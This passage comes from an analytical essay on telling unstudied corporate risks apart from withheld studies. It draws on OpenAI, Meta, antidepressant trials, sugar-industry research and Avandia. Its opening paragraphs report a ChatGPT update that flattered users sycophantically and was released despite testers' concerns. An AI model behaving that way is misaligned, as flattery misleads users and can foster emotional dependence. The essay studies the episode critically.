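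If OpenAI's account is accurate, the sycophancy of this update was formally an unstudied risk, because nobody had measured it. But staff had discussed sycophancy in general, and some testers had noticed something wrong with this version. A month earlier, OpenAI had also published research with MIT on a closely related risk, emotional use of ChatGPT.

The evidence supports criticising OpenAI for releasing the update after some of its testers had raised concerns, without first finding out what was bothering them. An outsider might instead have accused the company of hiding a sycophancy study that it had never run. Another, who had read the work with MIT, might have wrongly assumed that OpenAI checked every update for behaviour that could make users emotionally dependent.

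This account comes from OpenAI itself, and a gap in its tests is less embarrassing than a test result it ignored. But OpenAI also admitted overriding its testers' doubts. It could easily have left that out if it only wanted to make the problem look like bad luck.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. If it published no sycophancy result for a model released before May 2025, it probably had none. For later models it should have one, unless it broke its promise, so a missing result would suggest that OpenAI withheld it rather than left the risk unstudied.

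### Meta's Project Mercury

Project Mercury, Meta's research on what happens when people stop using Facebook, became public in November 2025, when lawyers for US school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat filed a brief that quoted internal Meta documents. The lawyers had obtained the documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records.

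According to the brief, as described in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025), Meta began the project in 2019 to study how its apps affect polarisation, news consumption, well-being and everyday social interactions. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) dates the research to 2020 and reports that Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. An earlier version of the story, in The Jakarta Post (2025), said the study also covered Instagram, but the later version mentions only Facebook.

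The school districts allege that Meta did not publish these findings, called off further work, and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. Firstpost reports that the project was meant to have additional stages. At least one researcher disagreed with dismissing the findings, writing that the Nielsen study "does show causal impact on social comparison" and adding an unhappy face.

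Another employee compared Meta to the tobacco companies. Insurance Journal presents this as a worry about keeping quiet over negative findings. Legal Reader has a longer quotation, in which the employee asks whether, if the results were bad and Meta did not publish them and they leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company that knew cigarettes were harmful. The employee may have written this before knowing the results. If so, it shows that someone at Meta thought the company might withhold a bad result, but it is not evidence that the result was bad.

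The school districts also accuse Meta of misleading Congress by saying it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Project Mercury contradicts that statement only if enough teenage girls took part for Meta to estimate the effect on them. Even then, a week of survey answers would be a limited measure of harm.

Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the researchers had designed the study to overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better after leaving Facebook because they expected to. He said a pilot showed that the design didn't work. According to Stone, the pilot found only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it, which is no evidence of how using it actually affects people.

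This objection is serious because researchers can't give people a placebo version of leaving Facebook, so everyone in such an experiment knows whether they have left. A woman who has read for years that social media causes depression may report feeling better after a week away even if Facebook had no effect on her. Meta also seems to have raised the objection at the time. Its internal comment about the media narrative can be read as the same argument, since news coverage is one reason people might expect to feel better. If so, Stone did not invent the explanation after the documents came out.

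But a company can apply a valid objection selectively. Suppose the pilot had found that people felt lonelier without Facebook. Participants who relied on Facebook to keep up with friends would have expected to feel lonelier, so the result would have had the same flaw. There is some reason to doubt that Meta would have discarded that result, because its researchers had used an unusually lenient statistical threshold when reporting benefits to well-being.

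Internal records could help settle the matter. They would support Meta's explanation if they showed that the team had written down, before the pilot, how it would measure expectations and what result would end the project. If nobody mentioned expectation effects until the results came in, that would look much worse for Meta. Stone's description of the findings also implies that the researchers knew which participants thought Facebook was bad for them. If so, they could have checked whether the other participants felt better too.

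Meta's explanation is a better reason for ending the study than for keeping it secret. Other researchers were running similar experiments and would have benefited from a short report on why this design failed. But scientists in every field leave failed pilots unpublished, and few people would expect a company to write one up.

In Meta's reply, Stone confirmed that the study took place, described its result and agreed that the company had ended it early. The two sides disagree about why it ended. The brief contains one side's selection of the evidence, and Stone called its quotations cherry-picked. The underlying documents were not public when the lawyers filed it, and Meta asked the court to strike them. Stone said the company objected to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal, not to unsealing itself. The federal court in Northern California set a hearing for January 26, 2026.

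According to Carrier Management, the school districts claim in the same brief that Meta avoided gathering evidence by blocking tests of safety features, because it feared the features would harm growth. Meta disputes this, as it does similar allegations about its virtual-reality research.

### The published experiments on leaving Facebook

Stone also argued that Project Mercury had only confirmed what other deactivation studies had already made public. The best known is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues. They recruited 2,743 American Facebook users shortly before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much each would want to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. About 61% would do it for less than $102. The researchers randomly assigned those users either to be paid to leave Facebook or to carry on as usual.

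Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day for the average participant. It improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, with significant improvements in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. This is a small effect, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th if scores follow a bell curve. But it was 25% to 40% of the effect an earlier review found for psychological treatments such as self-help and individual therapy. Several weeks after the experiment, the people who had left were still spending about 22% less time on Facebook's mobile app than the others.

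Project Mercury also found less depression and anxiety, although its participants left for one week instead of four. Press reports on the brief do not give the size of Mercury's effects, which could be as small as 0.09 standard deviations or much larger. A small effect would support Stone's claim that the pilot added little to public knowledge, but a large one would have been worth reporting despite doubts about the method.

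Stone's objection about expectations also applies to the published experiment, because its participants knew whether they had left Facebook and rated their own well-being. When Allcott and colleagues asked about people's mood in short daily text messages, the effect was positive but not statistically significant. Expectations may affect people's answers more when they look back over several weeks than when they describe how they feel at that moment. Or the text messages may have been too crude to detect such a small difference.

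Meta researchers later took part in two larger randomized experiments, which ran before the 2020 US election and came out as a working paper in April 2025. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. The difference for Instagram was 0.04. So Meta has not concealed every finding that people feel slightly better without its products, but it ran these experiments with outside academics and could not have dropped them as quietly as an internal project.

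### Why repeating a study reveals little about the company

Nobody could have deduced from the experiment by Allcott and colleagues that Project Mercury existed. They would have got the same result whether or not Meta had studied the question, so their paper is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1). The experiment may have prompted Meta to run its own version, since the economists' first draft appeared in January 2019 and Meta began its project that year. But a reader of the paper could only have guessed that Meta would do this.

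An outside study can change what outsiders should infer from a company's silence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company has studied a risk, and that it would publish a good result and withhold a bad one. If half of all such studies turn out badly, the company's silence lowers the chance that it has a study to 18%. Then a university team studies the same product and gets a bad result, so an outsider now thinks any study by the company would have had a 90% chance of turning out badly. The company would then probably be silent even if it had a study, so the estimate rises to 28%. More outside studies with the same result could bring the estimate closer to 30%, but not above it.

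Outside studies are useful for other reasons. Users can learn about the risk from them, which is often what matters most, and regulators can infer what a hidden study would probably contain. They also give the company a chance to admit it already had the answer.

The credibility of such an admission depends on what the company gains by it. When a university reports that chatbots help lonely people, a company that claims to have found this years ago is boasting, and should be able to produce the study. When the study finds harm, saying "we already knew" can be used against the company in court, so it is more likely to be true. But a company under criticism may want to show that it took a problem seriously before anyone else noticed it. Stone had a different reason to mention the published research on deactivation. The brief had already revealed Meta's study, and he could make it seem less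 important by pointing out that others had found the same thing.

A company that calls an outside finding "consistent with what we see internally" might have a randomized trial or a few anecdotes, so such a vague admission needs checking. When the company collected its data also matters, as it does for a study that comes out after a newspaper investigation. If the company finished its analysis before the outside study was published, it had evidence that the public lacked. GlaxoSmithKline, for example, analysed the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia before an outside cardiologist published his own analysis.

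## Testimony from current and former staff

People who worked on a study can tell outsiders that it exists and, if a manager told them, why the company would not release it. But they usually saw only part of the company, and they may have misread a decision or resent whoever made it. The most detailed public accounts come from current and former staff of Meta and OpenAI.

### Meta's virtual-reality research

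In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers alleged that the company had blocked, edited and deleted research on harm to children, much of it about virtual-reality headsets. They filed their disclosure with Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, according to Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents them. One of the six, Jason Sattizahn, who had worked at Meta for more than six years, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month and later answered senators' questions in writing.

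In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn says Meta's lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage, from its design to the choice of who could read the results. He says they told him that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the answer. He also says they edited the results in almost every internal report he wrote after 2021, when another employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed Meta's research. Meta denies that its lawyers could approve or reject research projects, and says they never edit results.

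His allegations cover several of the patterns that an outsider would want to tell apart.

| What Sattizahn alleges | Did Meta have a study? | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers refused whole studies because the data would be risky to hold | No | Avoided knowledge |
| Lawyers ruled out analyses that might make a product look harmful | It had data but no result | Avoided knowledge |
| After a study found psychological harm, a lawyer cut questions about emotions from later surveys | Yes, the earlier one | Avoided knowledge |
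| Meta erased data on the grooming of children | Yes | Suppressed study, if the content was the reason |
| Lawyers edited results in internal reports | Yes | Suppressed findings, hidden even from colleagues |

One of Sattizahn's studies found that experiences in Meta's virtual reality caused emotional and psychological harm, particularly to women. A company lawyer then told him to remove every existing survey question about emotion or psychological well-being. He objected that this would make it harder to learn how to prevent the harm. By his account, the lawyer answered, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

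If he remembers correctly, Meta knew about a harm and then stopped collecting the data that would have shown whether it was continuing. The company could later have said truthfully that its recent surveys had found no sign of psychological harm. The lawyer's remark suggests that she saw no scientific reason for the change, but it doesn't show who ordered it.

According to Whistleblower Aid, a teenager told researchers that his sibling, who was under ten, regularly received sexual advances from strangers in virtual reality. When The Washington Post asked about erased data, Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever said that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn replies that the rules did not apply, because his team had not interviewed the child or recorded anything that could identify them. He adds that the mother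 had consented anyway.

Meta's argument may be stronger than he allows. European privacy law covers information about anyone who can be identified, even indirectly, and a researcher who knows the family can work out who the younger sibling is. That would be a reason to remove identifying details, but Meta could still have kept an anonymous note that one family had reported sexual advances towards a child under ten. The privacy explanation is believable if Meta kept such notes, but if it deleted those too, privacy was probably not the only reason.

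Meta also says that it has approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn answers that the six never accused Meta of doing no such research, and that they ran many of those studies themselves under the restrictions they now complain about. He considers the number irrelevant if the studies avoided collecting data on actual harm.

The count can't settle the dispute because it leaves out the proposals Meta refused. Meta would have approved 180 studies whether its lawyers turned down the 20 out of 200 proposals that asked about grooming or body image, or five out of 185 that had poor methods. An outsider would need to see the refused proposals, and the original versions of the approved ones in case the lawyers changed their questions.

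The figure does help outsiders work out whether studies exist. Someone who can find only a handful of publications on safety in Meta's virtual reality now knows that there may be many more studies to ask for. But Meta counted the studies it approved, and it may never have finished some of them.

Some of the alleged avoidance concerned users' ages. Sattizahn says a research director told him that better age data would probably force Meta to remove many accounts. US children's privacy law puts duties on companies that actually know a user is under 13, so not knowing can protect a company legally. Whistleblower Aid also reports that one researcher felt uneasy about instructions to avoid evidence of harm to children, and a manager told them to "swallow that ick".

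### What the documents add

The six researchers gave Congress thousands of pages of internal documents along with their sworn declarations. On September 16, 2025, ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the allegations. The letter's footnotes show which claims rest on documents and which on the researchers' word.

| Claim in the senators' letter | Evidence the senators cite |
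|---|---|
| Meta's "Social Issues Protocol" required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide and bullying | Documents |
| More than half of teenagers lie about their age on Meta's headset | Documents and one declaration |
| Legal staff altered and blocked work on teenagers' safety and required the destruction of data | Documents and two declarations |
| Legal staff gave "regulatory concerns" and reputational risk as reasons for refusing proposals | A document and one declaration |
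| Researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image | Two declarations |
| Meta deleted reports of abuse and changed outcomes to look more positive | Two declarations |

Outsiders can be most confident about the review procedure and about what Meta's researchers found. The claim that Meta changed outcomes is one of the most damaging, but the senators cite only declarations from two researchers, including Sattizahn, to support it. Supporting documents may exist that the senators did not cite, though fewer would be left to find if Meta deleted data as alleged. Two drafts of the same report, from before and after a lawyer's review, would be much better evidence than another declaration.

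Documents can also mislead, because someone selected them. Lever called the disclosure "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". The researchers had little reason to include a message in which a lawyer approved a difficult study without changes. The senators asked Meta for every research application concerning minors under the protocol, with the reasons for any rejection. Those records would address Lever's complaint and fill the gap left by the figure of 180.

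One document shows that Meta surveyed parents in December 2023 about children's use of generative AI. The parents were worried about inappropriate content and wanted more controls. The survey shows that Meta had done some research on the subject, but it measured parents' fears, so it isn't evidence that Meta had studied how its chatbots affected children. The senators asked for that research separately.

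Unable to study harm to children directly, the researchers got around the restrictions by reading reviews in the headset's app store. Horizon, Meta's social platform, had the most complaints about underage users, sexual violence, gambling and paedophilia. Few users write reviews, so they are a poor measure of how common a harm is, but anyone could have counted these complaints without a whistleblower and asked Meta what it had done about them.

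### OpenAI's economic research

Tom Cunningham, an economist who co-wrote OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, left the company in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, he had become frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of his team had also left.

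In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, according to four people familiar with the matter. This would be a change from 2023, when its researchers helped write *GPTs are GPTs*, which estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's departure in a message to staff. He wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects but also build solutions to the problems it pointed out, because it was putting AI into the world and people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes. A spokesman told WIRED that the economic research team studied possible disruption as well as benefits.

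Cunningham's message is good evidence that he saw a conflict between research and advocacy. He wrote it when he left, and his readers knew the team well enough to notice an exaggeration. He had also worked as an economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, so he could compare OpenAI with other technology companies. He now works at METR, which evaluates AI models. But the reported parts of the message don't identify a finished paper that OpenAI blocked, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the company suppressed studies or discouraged people from starting them.

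In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), an essay for The New York Times, the journalist Jasmine Sun describes how OpenAI's economic message changed after Chris Lehane, a veteran lobbyist, joined in April 2024. Multiple sources told her that he and his team "appeared to deprioritize" research that "could produce unflattering results". The examples were AI's environmental impact, gender and urban-rural gaps in ChatGPT use, how ChatGPT guides users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasting.

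Her wording is cautious. A result that a study *could* produce may not exist yet, and a team can deprioritise a project by never starting it. To tell whether any of these projects was a suppressed study, an outsider would need to know whether it had results when the work ended. OpenAI's other publications contain a few hints.

| Project | Public sign that OpenAI had relevant data | What is still unknown |
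|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact | In June 2025 Altman gave a figure for the energy used by an average query, about 0.34 watt-hours | Whether anyone had estimated the total impact |
| Gender gap in use | *How People Use ChatGPT* reported on it | Whether the other project had reached a less favourable result |
| Urban-rural divide in use | None found | Whether anyone had matched use to location |
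| Guidance on careers | The same paper sorted conversations by subject | Whether anyone had examined the advice itself |
| Long-run forecasting | None found | Whether a draft forecast existed |

The gender gap shows why the question has to be asked about each project separately. The day after *How People Use ChatGPT* came out, OpenAI said at an event that the gap was shrinking, so the company had studied the subject and published a reassuring result. The project on Sun's list might have found something worse, such as that men and women benefit unequally from ChatGPT. It might equally have been a follow-up that nobody thought was worth doing.

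One employee who had worked with Lehane gave Sun stronger evidence, saying that whenever someone wrote a paper about a negative aspect of AI, Lehane would refuse to release "something about a problem until we have a solution for it". This implies that such papers existed, although the employee did not name any or connect them with the five projects.

If Lehane applied that rule, the papers it held back were suppressed studies. He may have had a decent motive, since reporting job losses without proposing a remedy might cause alarm and help nobody. The rule would still make the public record look better than the underlying research, because it would hold back only papers that report a problem without a solution.

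Kwon's message makes the employee's account more believable, since it shows that a senior executive had already told staff that OpenAI should offer solutions along with problems. But a company can follow that principle and still publish a problem before solving it. Only one unnamed employee supports the disputed claim that publication had to wait until there was a solution.

Lehane gave Sun a different explanation. He said he wanted economists on his global affairs team to inform public policy, not do "niche" academic research: "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." That explanation fits long-run forecasting, where economists disagree about whether anyone can say much, better than it fits the other projects. Local governments consider environmental impact when deciding whether to allow data centres, and a difference in AI use between cities and rural areas would matter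 to anyone planning job training.

OpenAI's own proposals also call for such research. As Saunders points out in *AI Politics 13*, OpenAI published a policy paper in April 2026 that proposed safety-net payments triggered when measures of job displacement pass a set level. Someone would have to measure displacement for the payments to work.

Saunders's summary also shows how a claim can grow as people repeat it. He writes that Lehane "killed or sidelined" the five projects, that OpenAI started a study of the gender gap and dropped it, and that Sun's reporting suggests the company produced long-run forecasts and withheld them. Sun reported neither the dropped study nor the withheld forecasts. Someone who read only Saunders would count at least one suppressed study, although Sun's sources described a change of priorities.

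Sun writes in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (Sun, 2026) that she spent two and a half months reporting for the essay and conducted more than 50 interviews. Only some of the people she interviewed would have known about OpenAI's unpublished research, and readers can't tell how many.

### Emotional attachment to ChatGPT

OpenAI's work on emotional attachment shows how a company can go from not studying a risk to publishing on it within a year. The New York Times traces the work to advanced voice mode, which OpenAI demonstrated in May 2024. During the demonstration, the voice sighed, paused for breath and flirted so much that staff cut the sound. Outside testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the tests ended.

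At that point OpenAI was informally aware of the risk but had no systematic evidence. In its GPT-4o system card, published that August, the company warned that users might come to rely on the model emotionally and said the subject needed more study. An outsider reading this could reasonably have concluded that the risk was still unstudied.

That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT ran their joint survey and experiment. In the experiment, they randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

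Compared with text, the chatbot's voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users. The results came out in March 2025. Outsiders who noticed OpenAI's silence on attachment that January would have been right to suspect that a study existed, but wrong to assume the company was suppressing it.

This is a case of an unstudied risk because OpenAI had reportedly never studied its users' attachment before. Outsiders can't check that, and it is harder for staff to be right that no study exists than that one does. Someone who ran a study can confirm it from their own work, but ruling one out requires knowing about everyone else's work too.

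A staff member's statement that a risk was never studied is stronger evidence if that person would probably have heard about a study. Suppose a researcher designing a new study would have had a 90% chance of hearing about any earlier one. If she honestly says there was none, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and someone who started at even odds should lower the chance of an earlier study to 9%. An engineer on an unrelated team might have had only a 20% chance of hearing about it. If he honestly says there was none, the ratio is 0.8, and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%.

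The study is also evidence against the idea that OpenAI never publishes a problem without a solution. It came out almost a year after Lehane arrived, linked heavy use with loneliness, and did not offer a solution. But safety researchers ran it, so a rule for economists on the global affairs team may not have covered them. Working with a university also made the study harder to drop.

### Different accounts of publishing at OpenAI

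Former staff disagree about how much OpenAI holds back and why. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year there and helped build its coding tool Codex, published *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025. He wrote that safety received more attention than outsiders might guess, with many people working on practical risks such as self-harm and the use of models to make biological weapons. He added that most of this work was unpublished and that OpenAI should do more to publish it.

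French-Owen's remark is useful because he was defending OpenAI and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much it kept to itself. If he is right, outsiders should think it more likely that OpenAI has studied any given practical risk, even if it has published nothing about it. His remark is little evidence of why OpenAI left work unpublished, since he did not describe anyone blocking a paper, and an engineer building a product might not have heard if someone had.

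Steven Adler, who used to work on OpenAI's safety team, is more suspicious. He told Sun that unless the industry's incentives change, "we shouldn't be surprised when companies cut corners". In a New York Times opinion piece in October 2025, he asked OpenAI to regularly publish figures on users' mental health, so that people would not have to take its word that things were improving. He was criticising the industry's incentives and a gap in OpenAI's published data that any reader could see. He did not allege in either statement that OpenAI had suppressed a particular study.

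Miles Brundage, the policy adviser who left in 2024, complained of publishing limits he had experienced himself. The staff accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A company could leave most of its safety work unpublished because engineers are busy, review policy papers strictly because executives worry about them, and still release a study of attachment because its safety team wanted it published. Staff from each part of that company would describe its publishing practices differently.

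These differences matter when an outsider applies testimony to a new risk. Cunningham's complaint is relevant to whether OpenAI has unpublished work on unemployment. It is much weaker evidence about biological weapons, because other people study that risk under different rules and there are good reasons to keep some of the results secret.

### Judging a witness

Even a witness in the right part of the company may know only part of what happened. Researchers usually learn that a proposal has failed, but managers and lawyers are the ones who discuss why. In the Meta case, the senators report allegations that staff used attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, to conceal research. If the allegations are true, the people best placed to explain the motive may be unable to speak about it.

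It helps to separate what a witness saw from what they concluded. Sattizahn reports that lawyers warned researchers of "negative outcomes" if they ignored legal advice. In one case, he says, they told him he might have to answer in public for what his research showed about Meta's products, and that this would be undesirable. He took this as a threat. A lawyer might agree on the wording but say it was meant as an accurate description of what happens to people whose emails end up in court.

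A grievance gives someone a reason to exaggerate, but it may also come from seeing good work blocked. Cunningham's frustration can't count against him if OpenAI caused it by doing what he described. An outsider should worry more about a witness whose account becomes more dramatic over time, or who gains from a particular version of events. The Meta researchers could in principle earn a reward for their filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but they made their declarations under oath, and several of them agree on specific points.

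Large companies will almost always have some unhappy former researchers. Suppose one in 100 departing researchers is convinced that managers buried important work, even at a company where nobody did. A company that has lost 20 researchers then has an 18% chance of having at least one such critic, and a company that has lost 500 has a 99% chance, so the existence of a critic is almost worthless as evidence against the larger company. A critic's account is better evidence if it includes a study's title, its sample size and the date of the meeting that ended it, because outsiders may be able to check those details later.

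Several witnesses are better than one only if they learned of the events separately. Suppose each account of a blocked paper is three times as likely if a manager really blocked it. Four people who each saw it happen would multiply the odds of the claim by 81, but if they all heard about it from the same colleague, they would multiply the odds by only about three. Sun's sources on OpenAI may include some of the people who spoke to WIRED. Readers can't tell, so they can't assume the two reports are fully independent.

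Anonymity makes such checks difficult, but some evidence would be lost without it. Sun found that people in the industry expressed more extreme concern about jobs in private and "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". Someone who trusted only named current employees would therefore underestimate how worried people in the industry are. A reporter who knows an anonymous source's job can at least judge whether the source was in a position to know, and a careful reporter will tell readers as much about that job as is safe.

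Staff also take a risk when they talk to outsiders. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI later said an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reported that the researchers say working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs.

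*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that the case shows AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the three fired employees broke a clear rule or did what their managers had asked. Their former colleagues may not know either, and people who are unsure what is allowed will probably avoid anything that might break the rules. If fewer of them speak to outsiders from now on, that will not mean OpenAI has fewer unpublished studies.

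## Lessons from industries whose files were opened

Outsiders can seldom check what an AI company's former staff say, because the relevant records are closed. But regulators' files, court documents and archives eventually revealed much of what drug, sugar and oil companies knew, so we can ask what an outsider could have noticed at the time.

### Antidepressants

Antidepressants provide the best evidence, because drug companies had to tell a regulator about their trials in advance. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration to those that appeared in journals. It covered 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients.

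The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, meaning that the drug had beaten a placebo on the measure the company chose beforehand. No publication could be found for 23 of the trials (31%). But of the 51 that were in journals, 48 (94%) appeared to be positive.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
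| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The 11 trials published as positive anyway are examples of partial release. Each article presented a different, favourable result as the main one, and nine omitted the disappointing result on the original measure. Together, the missing trials and the altered reports made the drugs look about a third more effective than in the FDA's data, although every drug still beat a placebo.

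This comparison was possible because the FDA's register lists trials before anyone knows their results. A company must register every trial it intends to use in an application for approval, and each trial's protocol must state exactly how the company will collect and analyse the data. When it applies, the company must report the results from those methods and hand over the raw data. Outsiders can get the FDA's reviews of this material from its website or through freedom of information requests.

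With a complete register of this kind, an outsider can tell an unstudied question, which has no entry, from a withheld study, which has an entry but no paper. Someone who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials and could not have known about the other 23. The FDA's register is incomplete, since it covers only trials meant to support an application.

The register also made a trial's non-publication strong evidence about its result. Companies left 22 of the 36 questionable or negative trials unpublished (61%), but only one of the 38 positive ones (3%). A trial was therefore about 23 times as likely to go unpublished if its result was disappointing. That figure only holds for studies known to exist, so an outsider can't apply it to an AI company's silence.

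Turner and colleagues say they don't know why the trials went unpublished. Companies may not have submitted them, or journals may have rejected them. But ordinary obstacles, such as lack of time or staff changes, should block some good results too. If disappointing trials had gone unpublished at the same 3% rate as good ones, about one would be missing instead of 22. So the results themselves probably explain most of the gap, even if journals were partly responsible.

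Journal readers had little warning that trials were missing. One common test for missing studies plots each trial's result against its size. Small trials vary more by chance, so the plot looks lopsided if the disappointing ones are missing. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* reports that plots of the published trials looked normal for all 12 drugs.

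The success rate was a better clue. The median published trial had 153 patients. If the drugs had worked as well as the journals suggested, a trial of that size, split evenly between drug and placebo, would have found a statistically significant benefit about 72% of the time. At that rate, about 37 of the 51 published trials would have been positive, but 48 were reported as positive. A careful reader could have worked this out and suspected selective reporting, but could not have told whether whole trials were missing or authors had switched measures.

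In a 2022 update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, companies reported seven accurately (47%), compared with 11% (a slightly revised figure) for the older drugs. By then, medical journals and US law had begun to require public registration of trials, which probably helped, though lawsuits and bad publicity might have had the same effect.

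Six of the newer trials were still unpublished. Employees of one manufacturer referred to one of them in a review article as "data on file", but its existence was already clear from the FDA's files.

### Sugar and Project 259

In 1968 the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry body, began paying W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham to study whether gut bacteria influence how sugar affects fats in the blood. Pover planned to compare ordinary rats with rats raised free of bacteria. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reconstructs the project from the industry's internal documents.

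The first awkward result, from preliminary work, was that rats fed sugar had less of a substance in their urine that inhibits the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than rats on a basic diet. Other scientists had linked high levels of this enzyme to bladder cancer. In August 1970, Pover reported that bacteria-free rats on a high-sugar diet had much lower triglycerides, a type of blood fat, than rats on the basic diet. He wrote that if the bacteria-free rats' triglycerides rose once they had normal bacteria, this would prove that the bacteria were responsible.

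Pover needed about 12 more weeks of funding to find out. In September the foundation's head of research, John Hickson, told industry executives that the project's value was "nil", and the foundation, which had paid for 27 months, did not extend the grant. Kearns and colleagues could find no published results from the project.

Project 259 was clearly stopped, and Kearns and colleagues suspect that the foundation stopped it because of what it was finding. The timing supports them. Under a 1958 US law, a food that caused cancer in animals could lose its official status as safe. In October 1969 the FDA had taken that status away from cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, after rats fed large amounts developed bladder tumours. The sugar industry had therefore just seen that a result like Pover's might lead the FDA to withdraw a food's safe status.

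But there is also an innocent reading. The project was behind schedule because equipment had arrived late, and the foundation was reviewing all its research during a reorganisation. The foundation knew about the enzyme result by September 1969, when the first grant ran out, and still funded the project for another year. An executive might also call a rat experiment worthless to the industry without being afraid of it. Pover hoped to find another funder, and Kearns and colleagues accept that he may not have found one, or that he may have finished the work but been unable to publish it.

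An outsider in 1971 would have had almost no evidence to work with. The foundation's later survey of its research from 1943 to 1972 listed no papers for Project 259. Anyone who read it could have asked Pover what he had found. A funder's list of projects can therefore serve as a crude register, though one project without a paper would hardly have stood out if others had none either.

### Avandia

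Outsiders had warnings about Avandia, the diabetes drug from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), from the start. According to the article *Rosiglitazone* (the drug's generic name), the small trials before its approval found 1.8 times the usual rate of events caused by poor blood supply to the heart, although this could have been chance. European regulators insisted on a larger trial, later called RECORD. In 1999 John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, warned at medical meetings and in letters to the FDA that the drug might harm the heart.

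GSK later did its own analysis of the question. The Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010) describes an analysis from autumn 2005 that covered 11,586 people in clinical trials. Those taking Avandia had a 29% higher risk of ischaemia, a reduced blood supply to the heart. GSK repeated the analysis in 2006 with 14,237 people and found a 31% higher risk.

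Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of rosiglitazone on the risk of myocardial infarction and death*, reached a similar conclusion from outside the company. GSK had offered Nissen data on individual patients only if a GSK statistician did the analysis, and Nissen refused. He and Wolski instead used trial summaries from journals, the FDA's website and GSK's public register. Across 42 trials, people taking rosiglitazone (Avandia) had a 43% higher risk of a heart attack, with a confidence interval of 3% to 98%.

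A reviewer for the journal leaked the paper to GSK before it came out. A company statistician checked it and found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings". GSK's head of research, Moncef Slaoui, told colleagues in an email that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all "come to comparable conclusions". When the journal published the paper thirteen days later, GSK announced that it strongly disagreed with it. A company's public rejection of an outside study is therefore poor evidence that its own data contradict the study.

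Nissen noticed another possible sign before his paper came out, when he met four GSK scientists and executives on May 10, 2007, and secretly recorded them. Nissen (2010) recalls in *Setting the RECORD Straight* that one asked him to suppose the unfinished RECORD trial had found a hazard ratio of 1.12, meaning a 12% higher risk. GSK says it did not look at the trial's results until four days later. The published ratio was 1.11. The executive may have already seen the result, or may have picked a plausible number that turned out to be close.

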